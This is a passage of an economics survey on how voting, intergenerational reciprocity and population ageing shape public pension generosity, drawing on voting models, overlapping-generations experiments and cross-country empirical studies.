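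Both candidates offer the policy that maximises the weighted welfare of all voters, and the groups whose votes respond most to policy get the most weight. Retirees may have more weight per head than workers because pensions matter more to them. If everyone responds equally, *ω* is 1. In an earlier paper, *Sustaining Social Security* (2005), Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt note that the usual median-voter model with a majority of workers corresponds to an *ω* of zero, because the outcome depends only on what workers want.

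People in the full model work for 30 years and are retired for another 30, living on their savings and a pension. They care only about themselves, and no vote binds later voters. Even so, workers have a reason not to oppose pensions too strongly. When they pay contributions, they save less, so capital becomes scarcer and their remaining savings earn a higher return. The next generation of workers earns lower wages because it has less capital to work with, but it is too young to vote.

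Let *N* be the number of workers per retiree, *α* the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and *β* the value people put on welfare in retirement relative to welfare while working. The chosen contribution rate is

*s* = [*ω*(1 − *α*) − *αN*(1 + *αβ*)] / [(1 − *α*)(*ω* + *N*(1 + *αβ*))],

or zero if this is negative. If *α* is zero, retirees earn nothing from savings, and the formula reduces to the one in the simple model.

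For the United States, Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt set *α* at 0.28 and chose the other values to match the 12.4% contribution rate in 2000 and the return on savings. This gave a *β* of 0.45 and an *ω* of 0.92. As the population ages, the model's contribution rate rises to 14.3% in 2020, 15.8% in 2030 and about 16% in 2050. In 2006 the American scheme's trustees estimated that it could pay all promised benefits if the rate rose immediately to 16.1%, or keep the existing rate if it cut all benefits by 22%. Because the model's rate rises only gradually, Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt expected benefits to fall short of the promise, but by less than 22%.

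A pension can fall short of the level set by law and still rise relative to wages. With the American values, the formula gives a pension of about 17% of the wage in 2000 and 20% once the contribution rate reaches 16%. These figures are low because retirement in the model lasts as long as working life. Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt predict that ageing will "eventually" reduce benefits per retiree. But under the formula, the pension starts to fall relative to the wage only when *N* drops below about 0.7, meaning each generation is more than a quarter smaller than the one before. For the ageing they studied, contributions and pensions therefore both rise relative to wages in the model.

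The model matched American contribution rates from 1970 to 2000 fairly well, but its forecast for 2020 was wrong because the rate stayed at 12.4%. One likely reason is that the model requires a balanced budget, while the American scheme has a trust fund that can cover a shortfall for some years, so Congress could postpone choosing between higher contributions and lower benefits.

The model also implies that voters choose larger pensions than a government that considered future generations would. At the population growth rate of 2000, such a government would set a contribution rate of 7.9%, rather than the 12.4% that voters choose. Under the voters' choice, retirees consume 9% more than workers, although each retiree has 8% less political weight.

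An extended version of the model also casts doubt on Becker's view that pensions will be held down because funding them discourages work. It lets workers choose their hours and lets the government impose another tax on wages and return the money to workers. The pension contribution follows the same path as before, but the other tax falls to zero by 2030 and people work more. This result again relies partly on the logarithms, which imply that when a worker's take-home wage falls, she wants to work less because each hour pays less and more because she is poorer, and the two effects cancel out exactly.

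Pensions affect the return on savings only in a fairly closed economy. If people can invest abroad, the amount a small country saves has almost no effect on that return. *The Political Arrangement of Pay-as-you-go Pension Systems* (Ciurilă and Romp, 2015) therefore gives workers a different reason to accept contributions. In its model, later governments pay larger pensions to retirees who have less saved. Contributing more now leaves workers with smaller savings, so they can expect larger pensions.

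When population growth slows in this model, contributions rise but each retiree's pension falls. When savings earn a poor return, both contributions and pensions rise. Ciurilă and Romp also object that in Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt's model the contribution rate does not depend on the average or the uncertainty of population growth, so that model cannot explain why pensions differ so much between countries.

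### When retirees are very few

With parameter values for the United States, Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt's formula gives no pension if there are more than about 2.1 workers per retiree. Retirees in the model do not become poor, because they own all the capital. With 40 workers per retiree, capital still earns 28% of national income, and a retiree would consume about 23 times as much as a worker. The government in the model would like to give some of this money to workers, but the model does not allow negative contributions, so voters cannot touch retirees' savings.

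Voters sometimes let governments take pension savings. *The Political (In)Stability of Funded Pension Systems* (Beetsma, Komada and colleagues, 2020) models a vote on whether the government should take the money in workers' pension funds, cut taxes, and give the workers pay-as-you-go pension rights instead. In the model, a majority always votes yes, because most voters gain more from lower taxes than they lose in future pensions. Poland began to shift contributions from pension funds to its pay-as-you-go scheme in 2011, and it nationalised part of the funds' assets in 2013. The model does not show that voters would take retirees' savings, because the government in it takes only workers' assets and leaves current retirees' pensions intact. Still, savings that a government can take are less secure than Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt assume.

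Retirees without savings depend on *ω*, the weight the government gives their welfare. In the simple model, a single retiree among 1,000 workers gets a pension equal to a worker's take-home pay if *ω* is 1, and nothing if *ω* is zero. The model does not explain why a government would value the retiree's welfare. If the weights come only from elections, people who cannot vote have no weight, even if their pensions would cost very little.

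In the example for Razin and colleagues' model, retirees do well even when there are few of them, because everyone gets the same payment. When almost all adults work, anyone who earns less than the average wage gains from the tax. More than half of workers usually earn less than the average, so the payment wins a majority even without retirees' votes. The example does not show whether workers would also vote for a pension paid only to retirees.

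In Becker's theory, small groups have an advantage because they cost taxpayers little and can organise more easily. But lobbying takes people and money, and the theory gives no point at which a group becomes too small to have enough of either. In Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin's account, retirees' free time helps them only if they can use it to influence the government.

Low cost can protect retirees if workers care about them even slightly. In the earlier example based on Tabellini's model, a worker on the average wage valued a unit for her parent at 0.3 of a unit for herself, and she voted against the pension when there were two workers per retiree. With four, her parent would get 4 units for each unit she paid, worth 1.2 to her, so she would vote for it. With 1,000, she would support at least a small pension if she valued a unit for her parent at just over 0.001. A worker who does not care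 about retirees, and whose government gives them no weight, would not pay even 0.05% of her wage unless she expected something in return.

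## The view that workers pay because they expect to be paid in turn

A worker who cares nothing for retirees may still pay their pensions if she believes her own pension depends on it. Hammond (1975), in *Charity*, used a simple game to show how that belief could keep a pension going among selfish people without a court to enforce it.

### The contract step by step

In Hammond's game, an endless line of people take turns. Each decides once, while young, whether to support the person before her, and in old age relies on the person after her. Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998), in *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, later ran the game in a laboratory with these payoffs, in Dutch guilders:

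| | The next person pays | The next person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | 50 | 15 |
| She refuses | 70 | 30 |

If the next person's choice does not depend on hers, a worker does better by refusing to pay. She gets 70 instead of 50 if the next person pays, and 30 instead of 15 if not. When everyone reasons this way, everyone ends up with 30, although they could all have had 50 if everyone had paid.

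Suppose instead that each worker pays if everyone before her paid, and otherwise refuses. A worker whose predecessors all paid knows that she will lose the next worker's support if she refuses. She gets 50 by paying and 30 by refusing, so she pays. A worker who comes after a default knows that the next worker will refuse her whatever she does. She gets 15 by paying and 30 by refusing, so she refuses. The threat to punish defaulters is believable because nobody has to give anything up to carry it out.

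Some other threats fail this test. Under tit for tat, each person copies the person before her, so a worker who follows a defaulter is supposed to refuse to pay. But if she refuses, the next person will copy her and she will get only 30, whereas if she pays, the next person will pay too and she will get 50. She therefore pays, and a defaulter who foresees this gets 70.

In 1985 the economist Sjoblom carried the idea over to repeated elections. Galasso and Profeta present a version with two living generations, in which workers are the majority and so decide the contribution rate. Workers vote for the agreed rate if every earlier electorate did, and otherwise for zero. Let *V* be a worker's lifetime welfare if she pays and later draws a pension, and *V*₀ her welfare if there is no pension at all. A worker who breaks the agreement may as well stop paying completely, because she loses her own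 pension either way, so her best alternative is *V*₀. She keeps the agreement if

*V* ≥ *V*₀.

After a default, voting for zero gives her *V*₀, while paying would give her less because she would get nothing back. The contract therefore holds if the pension leaves every deciding voter at least as well off as she would be without one.

The threat of losing a pension persuades workers to pay only if the pension is worth having. People in Sjoblom's economy cannot save, so even a modest pension is attractive. Where savings earn a good return, the pension is usually not worthwhile for young workers but is more likely to be for middle-aged ones, as in the three-generation example. Galasso and Profeta cite a calculation that, at several presidential elections, the American pension almost always offered a 44-year-old median voter a better return than other assets. Browning's argument thus explains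 why the deciding voter wants the pension, and the threat of retaliation explains why she can expect later voters to pay for it.

### How much confidence a worker needs

The condition above assumes that a worker who pays will certainly get her pension. Suppose instead that she thinks her chance of getting it is *q*, and that she is promised *r* units for each unit she pays. In the three-generation example, savings earn 80% per period, so she votes for the pension if *q* × *r* is at least 1.8.

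When each generation is 10% larger than the last, there are 2.31 workers per retiree (*r* = 2.31), and a middle-aged worker will pay only if she thinks she has at least a 78% chance of getting the pension. If the population is constant, *r* is 2.0 and she needs a 90% chance. At 1.8 she would have to be certain, and below that she would not pay even if she were. Wage growth of 1.5% a year would lower the first two thresholds to 58% and 67%, but they would still rise as the support ratio fell.

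In these figures, every middle-aged worker is 20 years from retirement. The next table gives the threshold for workers with more or fewer years left, again assuming constant wages, a 3% annual return on savings and a 20-year retirement.

| Years to retirement | Chance needed, 3 workers per retiree | 2 workers per retiree | 1.5 workers per retiree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 90% | Over 100% |
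| 15 | 42% | 63% | 83% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% | 51% |
| 5 | 12% | 18% | 24% |

When the number of workers per retiree falls from three to two, a worker's chance of receiving a pension must be 1.5 times as high to make contributing worthwhile. This hardly matters to someone close to retirement, because even a small chance of 20 years' pension is worth five years of contributions. But a 45-year-old who previously needed moderate confidence in the pension now needs near-certainty. A 25-year-old with 40 years to pay would do better by saving at any of these ratios, however much she trusted the pension. A pension in an ageing country is therefore threatened by the doubts of people in their forties and early fifties.

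The threshold can also be read as the share of the promised pension that a worker expects. With *r* at 2.31, a worker who is sure of a pension but expects a 22% cut is just as close to voting no as one who sees a 22% chance of getting nothing. A worker who disliked risk and relied on the pension for most of her retirement income would want better odds than these, but she would accept worse odds if she also distrusted her savings.

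This makes surveys of pension expectations hard to interpret. Most Belgians in the 2019 survey mentioned earlier were not counting on a state pension. If they meant they would probably get nothing, then according to the theory the Belgian pension is in serious danger. But some may have meant only that the pension would be too small to live on, and younger respondents had years to change their minds. It would be more useful to ask people in their forties and fifties how large a pension they expect and how sure they are of getting it.

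Workers may support a pension even if it is certain to end eventually. Suppose there is a 10% chance in each 20-year period that voters will abolish it for good. It then has only a 59% chance of surviving a century. But a middle-aged worker who needs to be 78% sure that it will survive the next period will keep paying, because the chance of that is 90%. A known end date would be much more damaging, because the last generation of workers would have no reason to pay, and the generation before it would foresee this and have no reason to pay either.

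### Making the promise harder to break

Several economists have added institutions or restrictions to the basic contract. In a model published in 1999, Thomas Cooley and Jorge Soares let the first electorate choose a constant contribution rate, which later electorates can only keep or abolish. This gives the pension something like a reputation, which one default would destroy. Beetsma and colleagues also assume that voters cannot restore a pension once they have abolished it, and find that under fairly weak conditions a majority always keeps a pay-as-you-go pension. They point out that funded pensions lack this protection. Workers who save for themselves are not paying an older generation, so later workers have no default to punish if a government takes the savings.

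In *Political Equilibria with Social Security*, Boldrin and Rustichini (2000) model voters who decide whether to pay current pensions and what pension to promise themselves. They find that voters might keep the system going because they expect the next generation to pay them in turn, or because contributions raise the return on savings, much as in Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt's model. They concentrate on outcomes where the generation that introduces the pension takes all the gain, leaving later voters indifferent between keeping it and ending it. An unexpected fall in births, or even slight doubt about what the next electorate will do, would then be enough to turn voters against it.

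Laurence Kotlikoff, Torsten Persson and Lars Svensson proposed in 1988 that the old could sell a social contract to the young. They were writing about governments that promise low taxes on savings and are later tempted to raise them, but the idea also fits pensions. Young people buy the contract because they expect to sell it when they are old, and a generation that breaks it has nothing to sell. The price still depends on what buyers expect the next buyers to pay, so a loss of confidence could destroy the contract's value as easily as it could destroy the pension.

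If retirees had a veto, workers would have less need to trust that the next generation will pay. Costas Azariadis and Vincenzo Galasso modelled a system in which workers propose a contribution rate and retirees choose between the proposal and the existing rate. Retirees reject any cut, so a worker who pays today knows she can block a default when she is old. According to Galasso and Profeta, the veto rules out paths on which contributions rise and fall in cycles, as well as those on which people save so much that a pension could make every generation better off.

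No constitution gives retirees a veto over pensions, so Azariadis and Galasso also let each electorate in their model choose between majority rule and a veto. They found that the possibility of a veto narrowed the range of outcomes even if no electorate granted one. A weaker form of veto exists in practice when a reform needs the approval of several bodies, as Bohn noted of the United States.

A veto over contribution rates would protect retirees less well in an ageing country. In the first section's worked example, the pension falls by more than a third relative to wages by 2050 if the contribution rate stays the same. Workers would not have to propose a cut for this to happen, so retirees would have nothing to veto. To keep the old replacement rate, retirees would have to persuade workers to pay more.

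### Many possible contracts

Reciprocity alone does not determine the size of the pension. In Hammond's game, everyone refusing to pay is as stable as everyone paying. In the voting version, a middle-aged worker gets the same 2.31 units per unit paid whether the contribution rate is 5% or 15%, so voters could sustain either rate. Galasso and Profeta report strong criticism of the whole approach because it allows almost any pension and so predicts very little.

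Hammond thought people would see that mutual support was in their interest and settle on it. That is a reason to expect some pension, but not a pension of any particular size. Later models predict a definite size by adding assumptions, such as Cooley and Soares's rule that the first electorate chooses a permanent rate, but the prediction then comes mostly from the added assumption. To predict how large a pension will be, the theory has to be combined with the votes and pressures described in the previous two sections.

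Ageing makes the gap more serious, because when the support ratio falls, the contribution rate and the replacement rate cannot both stay the same. Breyer and Craig (1995), in *Voting on Social Security*, call it irrational for voters to expect the present programme to last when they know that the electorate is changing. A different population will probably choose a different contribution rate. A common reply is that votes on pensions are rare, and Breyer and Craig count only five major changes in the size of the American programme between 1950 and 1995, although Congress debated it every two years. But that record is not especially reassuring to a worker of 45, who needs the promise to hold for 40 years.

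A better reply is that the contract can specify a path of contribution rates, or a rule such as Musgrave's. Workers and retirees would then have to agree on which changes break it. In *On the Political Economy of Social Security and Public Education* (2004), voters punish an electorate that lowers the tax funding pensions, but not one that raises it. Under such a rule, workers can respond to ageing by contributing more without anyone treating this as a default. The rule protects total spending but not each retiree's pension, which still shrinks if ageing outpaces the rise in contributions.

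### Memory and fresh starts

Workers can follow the rule "pay if everyone before you paid" only if they know what everyone before them did. In a 1998 article, V. Bhaskar studied what happens when they know less. A worker who can see only the previous generation's choice cannot tell whether a refusal to pay was a default or a justified punishment for an earlier default. If she punishes every refusal, people will hesitate to punish defaulters, but if she excuses every refusal, people will default.

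Workers can find out what happened to earlier public pensions, because the laws and accounts are public and millions of people notice if their pensions stop. It is much harder to agree on what that history means. Workers in 2050 may know exactly how an earlier parliament changed indexation and still disagree about whether it defaulted or fairly shared the cost of ageing.

A deeper objection is that one generation of workers could refuse to pay current retirees and then invite the next generation to start a new pension. The next generation might well accept, because in Hammond's game it gets 30 under permanent punishment and 50 under a new chain of mutual support. But if workers always forgive a default, each generation can get 70 by defaulting, so all default and the pension collapses.

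The possibility of forgiveness also raises the confidence threshold, because a worker weighs how much paying improves her chance of a pension. Suppose there is a 20% chance that later workers would support her even if she voted to default. With *r* at 2.31, she then needs a 98% chance of a pension if she pays, up from 78% without forgiveness. With *r* at 2.0, she would need 110%, which is impossible. Forgiveness therefore threatens the contract most when there are few workers per retiree.

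Cooley and Soares, like Beetsma and colleagues, avoid the problem by assuming that later votes are restricted. A more convincing answer is a rule that Offerman and colleagues call "defector-detector", under which workers punish a defaulter but not someone who punished a defaulter. A worker who refuses to support a defaulter still gets support from the next generation, so she ends up with 70, compared with 50 if she forgives the defaulter. She therefore has no reason to restart the pension early. The punishment lasts one generation, and then the pension resumes.

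Contributory pensions already apply a similar principle to individuals, since someone who has paid in for fewer years usually gets less. The principle would be harder to apply to a whole generation. If 55% of voters passed a default, withholding pensions from their generation would also punish the 45% who opposed it, and workers might reasonably refuse to let that minority go without.

### What people do in experiments

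Offerman and colleagues tested Hammond's game on 77 people at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. They placed participants in lines and gave each line a 10% chance of ending after every decision, so that nobody knew who would be last. Everyone could see all the earlier choices. Each person also wrote down what she would do after every possible sequence of earlier choices. The experimenters gave half the participants a recommendation, which they attributed to an earlier participant, to pay if everyone before them had paid and to refuse otherwise.

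Without the recommendation, people paid in 5 of 31 decisions, or 16%. With it, they paid in 11 of 30, or 37%. The difference was only marginally significant because each group had just four lines. Few people seem to think of the contract unprompted. Of the 39 who wrote strategies without the recommendation, 28 planned always to refuse, and only 2 made their choice depend on earlier payments in the way the theory requires. Of the 38 who received it, 20 made their choice depend on earlier payments in this way, but 16 still planned always to refuse. The journal version, *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (2001), reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that most people ignored the history even after the recommendation.

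In the group with the recommendation, people who refused to pay earned 42.50 guilders on average, while those who paid earned 36. With the payoffs in the game, paying is worthwhile if the next person is at least 43% likely to reward it and never supports someone who refused. People in this group paid 60% of the time when their predecessor had paid, but also 29% of the time when their predecessor had refused. With refusers supported that often, paying would have been worthwhile only if the chance of reward were at least 76%.

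Strict punishment did not help either. Offerman and colleagues used a computer to arrange the written strategies in random lines a million times. With the recommendation, the share who paid started at 37% and soon fell to 7%, while without it the share held steady at 18%. Once one player refused regardless of what others had done, everyone after them who followed the strict rule refused too. When the simulation replaced the strict rule with defector-detector, the share who paid averaged 23%.

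Other experiments found more generosity but little sign of a bargain. *Transfers and reciprocity in overlapping generations experiments* (1995) found that experienced players still made fairly large voluntary transfers, but that letting later players see and reward what earlier ones had given hardly affected the amounts. *Transfers and the effect of monitoring in an overlapping-generations experiment* (van der Heijden, Nelissen and colleagues, 1998) used a game of fixed length, in which the contract should break down from the last round backwards. Offerman and colleagues note that players in that experiment did not become more cooperative as they replayed the game. *The Poverty Game and the Pension Game* (van der Heijden and colleagues, 1998) compared direct exchange between two people with a chain of support like a pension, and found almost no relation in either game between what people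 received and what they gave.

Support for transfers weakens further when people can save. Van der Heijden, Nelissen and colleagues (1997), in *Intergenerational Transfers and Private Savings*, found that participants who could save gradually opted out of transfers, as one would expect if they doubted others would repay them. In a later experiment, *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018), two-person groups replaced either one member at a time or both at once. New members paid attention to the group's history when one old member stayed, but this did little to increase cooperation.

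These results count against the idea that people naturally adopt Hammond's contract. They are weaker evidence on whether electorates can sustain one, because the law makes pension contributions compulsory. In the laboratory, one person who refuses to pay can break the chain of payments, whereas a voter who wants to abolish the pension needs a majority. Suppose Offerman's participants had voted on whether to make everyone pay, after a history in which everyone had paid, and had voted as their written strategies suggest. In the group given the recommendation, about 22 of the 38 would have voted to continue, a majority. In the group without it, at most 11 of the 39 would have, and the pension would have ended.

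## Do older electorates get larger pensions?

Public pension spending has risen as rich countries have aged. In the 20 OECD countries that Breyer and Craig studied, social security benefits grew from an average of 6.3% of national income in 1960 to 11.9% in 1990. In most of these countries, the figures include some medical insurance for older people. One possible explanation for the growth is the influence of older voters. A 2023 London School of Economics article describes ageing democracies as gerontocracies in which "grey power" undercuts the investment needed to keep the welfare state affordable.

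But total spending also rises simply because there are more retirees. If spending per older person stays the same relative to national income per person of working age, the ageing that the OECD projects between 2025 and 2050 will raise spending as a share of national income by 58% without any new law. Studies of total spending therefore reveal little about retirees' political influence, and studies of what each retiree gets are more useful.

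Even a falling benefit per retiree is consistent with the median-voter account, since pensions fell relative to wages in four of the six countries in Galasso and Profeta's simulations. A better test compares electorates of different ages that have the same ratio of retirees to workers. When that ratio is fixed, total spending and the benefit per retiree must rise or fall together, and an older median voter should raise both.

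### Growth up to 1990

Breyer and Craig used data from 1960, 1970, 1980 and 1990, leaving ten years between observations so that governments had time to change the law. For each extra year in the median voter's age, pension spending was higher by 0.4 to 0.6% of national income. Spending per person over 60 was also 1 to 3% higher, but that estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The strongest pattern in Breyer and Craig's data was a rise in pension spending of about 2% of national income per decade, even after they allowed for ageing, economic growth, interest rates, inflation and income. Over 30 years, that roughly equals the whole average increase. They call this a puzzle, though they suggest that some schemes were still maturing. Where pensions depend on past contributions, a law reaches its full cost only when people who have contributed for a full career retire, so part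 of the growth may reflect votes cast decades earlier.

The economic historian Peter Lindert found in 1996 that ageing raises pension spending only up to a point. According to Galasso and Profeta, he estimated that total spending peaks at 305 people aged 65 and over per 1,000 people aged 20 to 64. The pension per retiree, relative to national income per person of working age, peaks sooner, at 224. Between the two points, the number of retirees grows faster than this relative pension falls, so total spending still rises. Profeta's theory also predicts a rise followed by a fall.

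The average OECD country had 220 older people per 1,000 of working age in 2000 and has about 330 now, which is past both of Lindert's peaks. If his curve still holds, further ageing should reduce even total spending. But the average was far below the peak of 305 when he wrote, so the falling part of the curve must be based on few observations. That makes it a poor guide to 2050, when the OECD expects the average to reach 520.

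### Did ageing shrink the welfare state?

Razin and colleagues reported that higher dependency ratios in the United States and Western Europe went with lower taxes on labour and less generous social transfers. Their model was meant to explain this surprising pattern.

Other economists soon challenged the evidence. According to *The Graying of the Median Voter* (Hollanders and Koster 2011), Richard Disney criticised the original study's measure of ageing, its inclusion of unemployment benefits in social security, and its assumption that spending adjusts without delay. Disney (2007) examined 21 OECD countries from the 1970s to the 1990s and found larger welfare states where there were more people over 65, as reported in *A Near Electoral Majority of Pensioners* (Sanderson and Scherbov 2007).

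The choice of measure can reverse a result. A ratio that counts children along with everyone else outside the labour force may fall as a population ages, because there are fewer children. Shelton (2008) re-estimated the model using the ratio of people over 64 to those aged 15 to 64. In one version, a higher ratio was associated with higher transfers per inhabitant, but in a more elaborate version there was no significant effect.

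These replies weaken the claim that ageing shrinks the welfare state, but they do not show that retirees became better off. Transfers per inhabitant rise automatically when a larger share of inhabitants is retired.

### Separating the median voter from the number of retirees

Markus Tepe and Pieter Vanhuysse studied 18 countries from 1980 to the early 2000s and found that ageing, measured by the dependency ratio, raised total pension spending but not individual pensions. They later argued that ageing delays large cuts in generosity and speeds up medium-sized ones. Governments that need to save money but fear older voters might well act this way.

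Hollanders and Koster did the most to separate the effect of older people's votes from the effect of their numbers. They collected OECD data at five-year intervals, first for 1980 to 2005 and then, in *Aging and the Politics of the Welfare State* (Hollanders and Koster 2013), up to 2010. Both papers compare each country with its own past, so lasting national differences cannot explain the results. Both start with 30 countries, but gaps in the data leave only 21 to 23 in the main estimates.

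The table shows the estimated effect of one extra year of median age. Breyer and Craig estimated the age of the median voter, while Hollanders and Koster used the median age of the whole population. Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| | Total spending, % of national income | Benefit per older person, % |
|---|---|---|
| Breyer and Craig, changes within countries | +0.39* | +1.2 |
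| Breyer and Craig, also using differences between countries | +0.59* | +2.6 |
| Hollanders and Koster, 2011, main estimate | +0.13 | −5.2* |
| Same data, without controls for each period | +0.26* | −1.3 |
| Same data, with the dependency ratio held constant | +0.22 | +2.2 |
| Hollanders and Koster, 2013, with the dependency ratio held constant | +0.12 | +3.4 |

Hollanders and Koster concluded in 2011 that an older median voter is associated with lower pensions, and in 2013 that the median voter's age makes no significant difference. They took both results as evidence against median-voter models. But the main 2011 estimate does not hold the number of retirees constant, so it mixes the effect of older voters with the effect of higher costs. The two estimates that do hold it constant are both positive.

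The estimates are also very imprecise. In the 2013 paper, plausible effects on benefits range from about −1% to +7% for each additional year of median age. An effect of 3% would matter a great deal, since a ten-year rise in the median age would raise pensions by about a third. The data are too weak to establish such an effect or rule it out.

The effect of the dependency ratio on total spending is clearer. In the 2011 paper, one more older person per 100 of working age raised spending by 0.20% of national income when the ratio was the only measure of ageing. At the sample averages, spending would have risen by about 0.29% of national income if pension rules had not changed. Spending therefore grew only about 70% as fast as the number of retirees, so the relative pension fell.

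If wages are about 60% of national income, Musgrave's rule, which keeps pensions in a constant ratio to take-home pay, would have raised spending by about 0.26%. That is within the estimate's margin of error of 0.12% to 0.28%. The result is therefore consistent with a government that gives each retiree a constant political weight, as in the earlier simple model, and with Becker's theory that this weight falls as retirees become more numerous. It is less consistent with the idea that older electorates protect every pension in full.

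The 2013 paper contradicts itself on benefits. Its abstract and conclusion state that a higher dependency ratio raised the benefit per retiree, but its table of results gives a negative effect. If the ratio is measured per ten people of working age, as its values suggest, ten more older people per 100 people of working age were associated with a benefit about a quarter below the sample average. This effect is not statistically significant in any of the paper's four alternative versions of the analysis, so it is only weak evidence that benefits fell, and it does not show that they rose.

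Taken at face value, the 2013 figures imply that if a country's median age rose by five years and it gained ten older people per 100 people of working age, it would spend an extra 2.2% or so of national income on pensions and pay each retiree about 8% less. In this example, older voters raise benefits while higher costs reduce them. Both the median-voter models and the cost-based models can produce that pattern.

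The same paper gives some support to theories of organised pressure. Where the unionised share of the workforce was ten percentage points higher, pension spending was higher by about 0.4% of national income, but the share of left-wing parties in government made no significant difference. Because unions mostly represent workers, who pay the contributions, this influence suggests that at least some organised workers defend pensions rather than simply opposing retirees over money.

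### Why the estimates disagree

The median age barely changes from one year to the next, so 30 years of data contain much less information than they seem to. The median age also rose in most rich countries at the same time as incomes, medical costs and the maturity of pension schemes. In their main 2011 estimate, Hollanders and Koster controlled for changes common to all countries in each period. This removes the shared trends but also most of the ageing, leaving only the differences between countries that aged faster and those that aged more slowly. When they dropped the controls, the effect on total spending doubled and the negative effect on benefits mostly disappeared.

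Pension spending also adjusts slowly. Suppose 80% of any increase in spending carries over from one five-year period to the next, and an extra year of median age immediately raises spending by 0.1% of national income. If the median age stays at its new level, the increase eventually grows to 0.5%. A static model, which relates spending only to current conditions, can miss much of this later growth. Dynamic models include past spending, but Hollanders and Koster decided against using one, partly because they would have lost the first period of data and their data already had many gaps.

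Causation may also run the other way. A generous pension may raise the median age by helping retirees live longer and by leading people to have fewer children, if they no longer need children to support them in old age. Breyer and Craig noted a similar problem with household size, since pensions allow older people to live on their own.

Finally, both teams divided spending by the number of older people, because they lacked counts of pensioners. If a country raises its pension age from 65 to 67, spending per person over 64 falls even if everyone who draws a pension gets as much as before, so the reform looks like a cut in every retiree's pension.

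### Evidence closer to the vote

Legislative votes show little about who supports pensions. Breyer and Craig mention a 1994 American law that restricted some benefits and made the Social Security Administration independent. The bargaining was already over when the law passed by 413 votes to 0.

Surveys measure what voters want more directly. Tito Boeri, Axel Börsch-Supan and Guido Tabellini reported in 2002 that most Italians and Germans opposed reforms that would cut pensions. People over 65 were only a fifth of Germans of voting age in 2000, so most of the German opponents must have been younger. Some would have been close to retirement, as Browning's argument requires. Others may have wanted to protect their parents, or expected to need the same support themselves. The size of the majority alone does not show how many people had each motive.

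Older voters may also influence parties that would not normally favour more spending. McDonald and Budge (2005), cited by Sanderson and Scherbov, found that in 21 democracies in the 1990s, a larger share of people over 65 was associated with higher social spending, whatever the governing party's ideology. Sanderson and Scherbov's own example is the prescription drug benefit for Americans over 65, which a Republican president proposed and a Republican Congress passed. However, Hollanders and Koster found no significant link in 2011 between median age and public health spending, although older voters would presumably want more of it.

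In a 1998 study that Sanderson and Scherbov also cite, the economist James Poterba avoided some of the problems with total spending by measuring spending per child. He found that spending per child in American schools fell as the proportion of older residents rose. When there are fewer children per adult, spending a given amount on each child costs taxpayers less, so a government that considered only costs would tend to spend more per child. The fall in spending therefore suggests that older people's votes had an effect, unless older people had moved to places that already spent less on schools.

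### Germany's closing window

In 2002 the economists Hans-Werner Sinn and Silke Uebelmesser forecast that German voters would stop supporting pension reform around the mid-2010s. Browning's argument implies that a reform that cuts both contributions and later pensions loses its majority once the median voter is old enough to be worse off under it.

Sanderson and Scherbov projected that people over 65 would make up 24% of Germans of voting age in 2010, 27% in 2020 and 39% in 2050, so retirees alone would not be a majority in any of those years. The median German of voting age was 18.8 years away from turning 65 in 2000, and they expected this gap to fall to 16.2 years in 2010 and 12.5 in 2020. The date when most voters would lose from reform therefore depends on how many years before retirement a worker starts to lose from it.

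That number depends heavily on what her savings earn. The table uses the same method as the earlier table on workers' confidence, with two workers per retiree, 20 years of retirement and no wage growth. It assumes everyone of voting age votes.

| Real return on savings | Workers lose from reform if they retire within | When the median voter reaches that point |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 21.6 years | Before 2000 |
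| 5% | 16.6 years | About 2009 |
| 6% | 14.9 years | About 2014 |

The method therefore puts the closing of the window for reform in the mid-2010s only if it assumes a fairly high return. At 3%, the window had closed before Sinn and Uebelmesser published. The method also leaves out grandfathering, which can remove the median voter's financial reason to object. The discussion of automatic adjustment rules below covers what Germany actually did.

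Sanderson and Scherbov also show why an older electorate need not care less about the future. They expect the median German of voting age in 2050 to be about 58, but to have as many years left to live as a 48-year-old had in 2000. The median in 2000 was 46, so the typical voter's remaining life would be only slightly shorter. But longer lives also mean the median voter can expect more years of pension, which gives her more reason to defend it.

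### What would separate votes from costs

Ageing changes both the electorate and the cost of pensions, so more data of the same kind will not easily separate the two effects. Researchers would learn more from cases where one changes without the other. For example, lowering the voting age makes the electorate younger without changing pension costs, but Sanderson and Scherbov calculate that a two-year reduction would hardly change pensioners' share of the electorate. Even if German parents could vote on behalf of their children, people over 65 would still have 33% of votes in 2050, compared with 39% otherwise.

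Retirees' share of voters can differ more between countries with the same number of workers per retiree when some workers are foreigners who pay contributions but cannot vote. Suppose two countries each have three workers per retiree, but one relies on many such foreign workers. Supporting a retiree costs each worker the same in both countries, but retirees make up a larger share of voters in the one with many foreign workers. Its pensions should be higher if votes determine pensions, but the same as the other country's if the government weighs everyone's welfare equally, whether or not they can vote.

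Referendums on a single pension question, such as those in Switzerland, are closer to the vote in the models than general elections are. If Browning is right, support for higher pensions should rise steadily as voters approach retirement. If people mainly want to help their parents, support should also be high among younger workers whose parents rely on the state pension, even if those workers do not expect one themselves. If workers support pensions because they expect to receive one in turn, support among workers of the same age should depend on how confident they are that later voters will keep paying.

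Researchers also need a better measure of the promise itself. They could calculate what a worker with a fixed career would receive at a given age under each year's law. Unlike total spending, this amount would not rise just because there are more retirees or an old scheme is maturing. It would also show whether a government had cut the pensions of people already retired or only those of people still working.

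## Who paid when governments reformed pensions?

In May 1981, Ronald Reagan's administration proposed that Americans who retired at 62 receive 55% of the full pension instead of 80%. The cut would have applied to everyone turning 62 from January 1982, giving some people less than eight months' notice. Svahn and Ross, in *Social Security Amendments of 1983*, call it the most controversial part of a package that Congress barely considered. In 1983, Congress cut the same pension from 80% to 70%. The full cut applied only to people born in 1960 or later, who would not turn 62 until 2022.

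The comparison suggests that governments can cut pensions if the people affected are young enough, although the 1983 law also took money from people who had already retired.

### The United States in 1983

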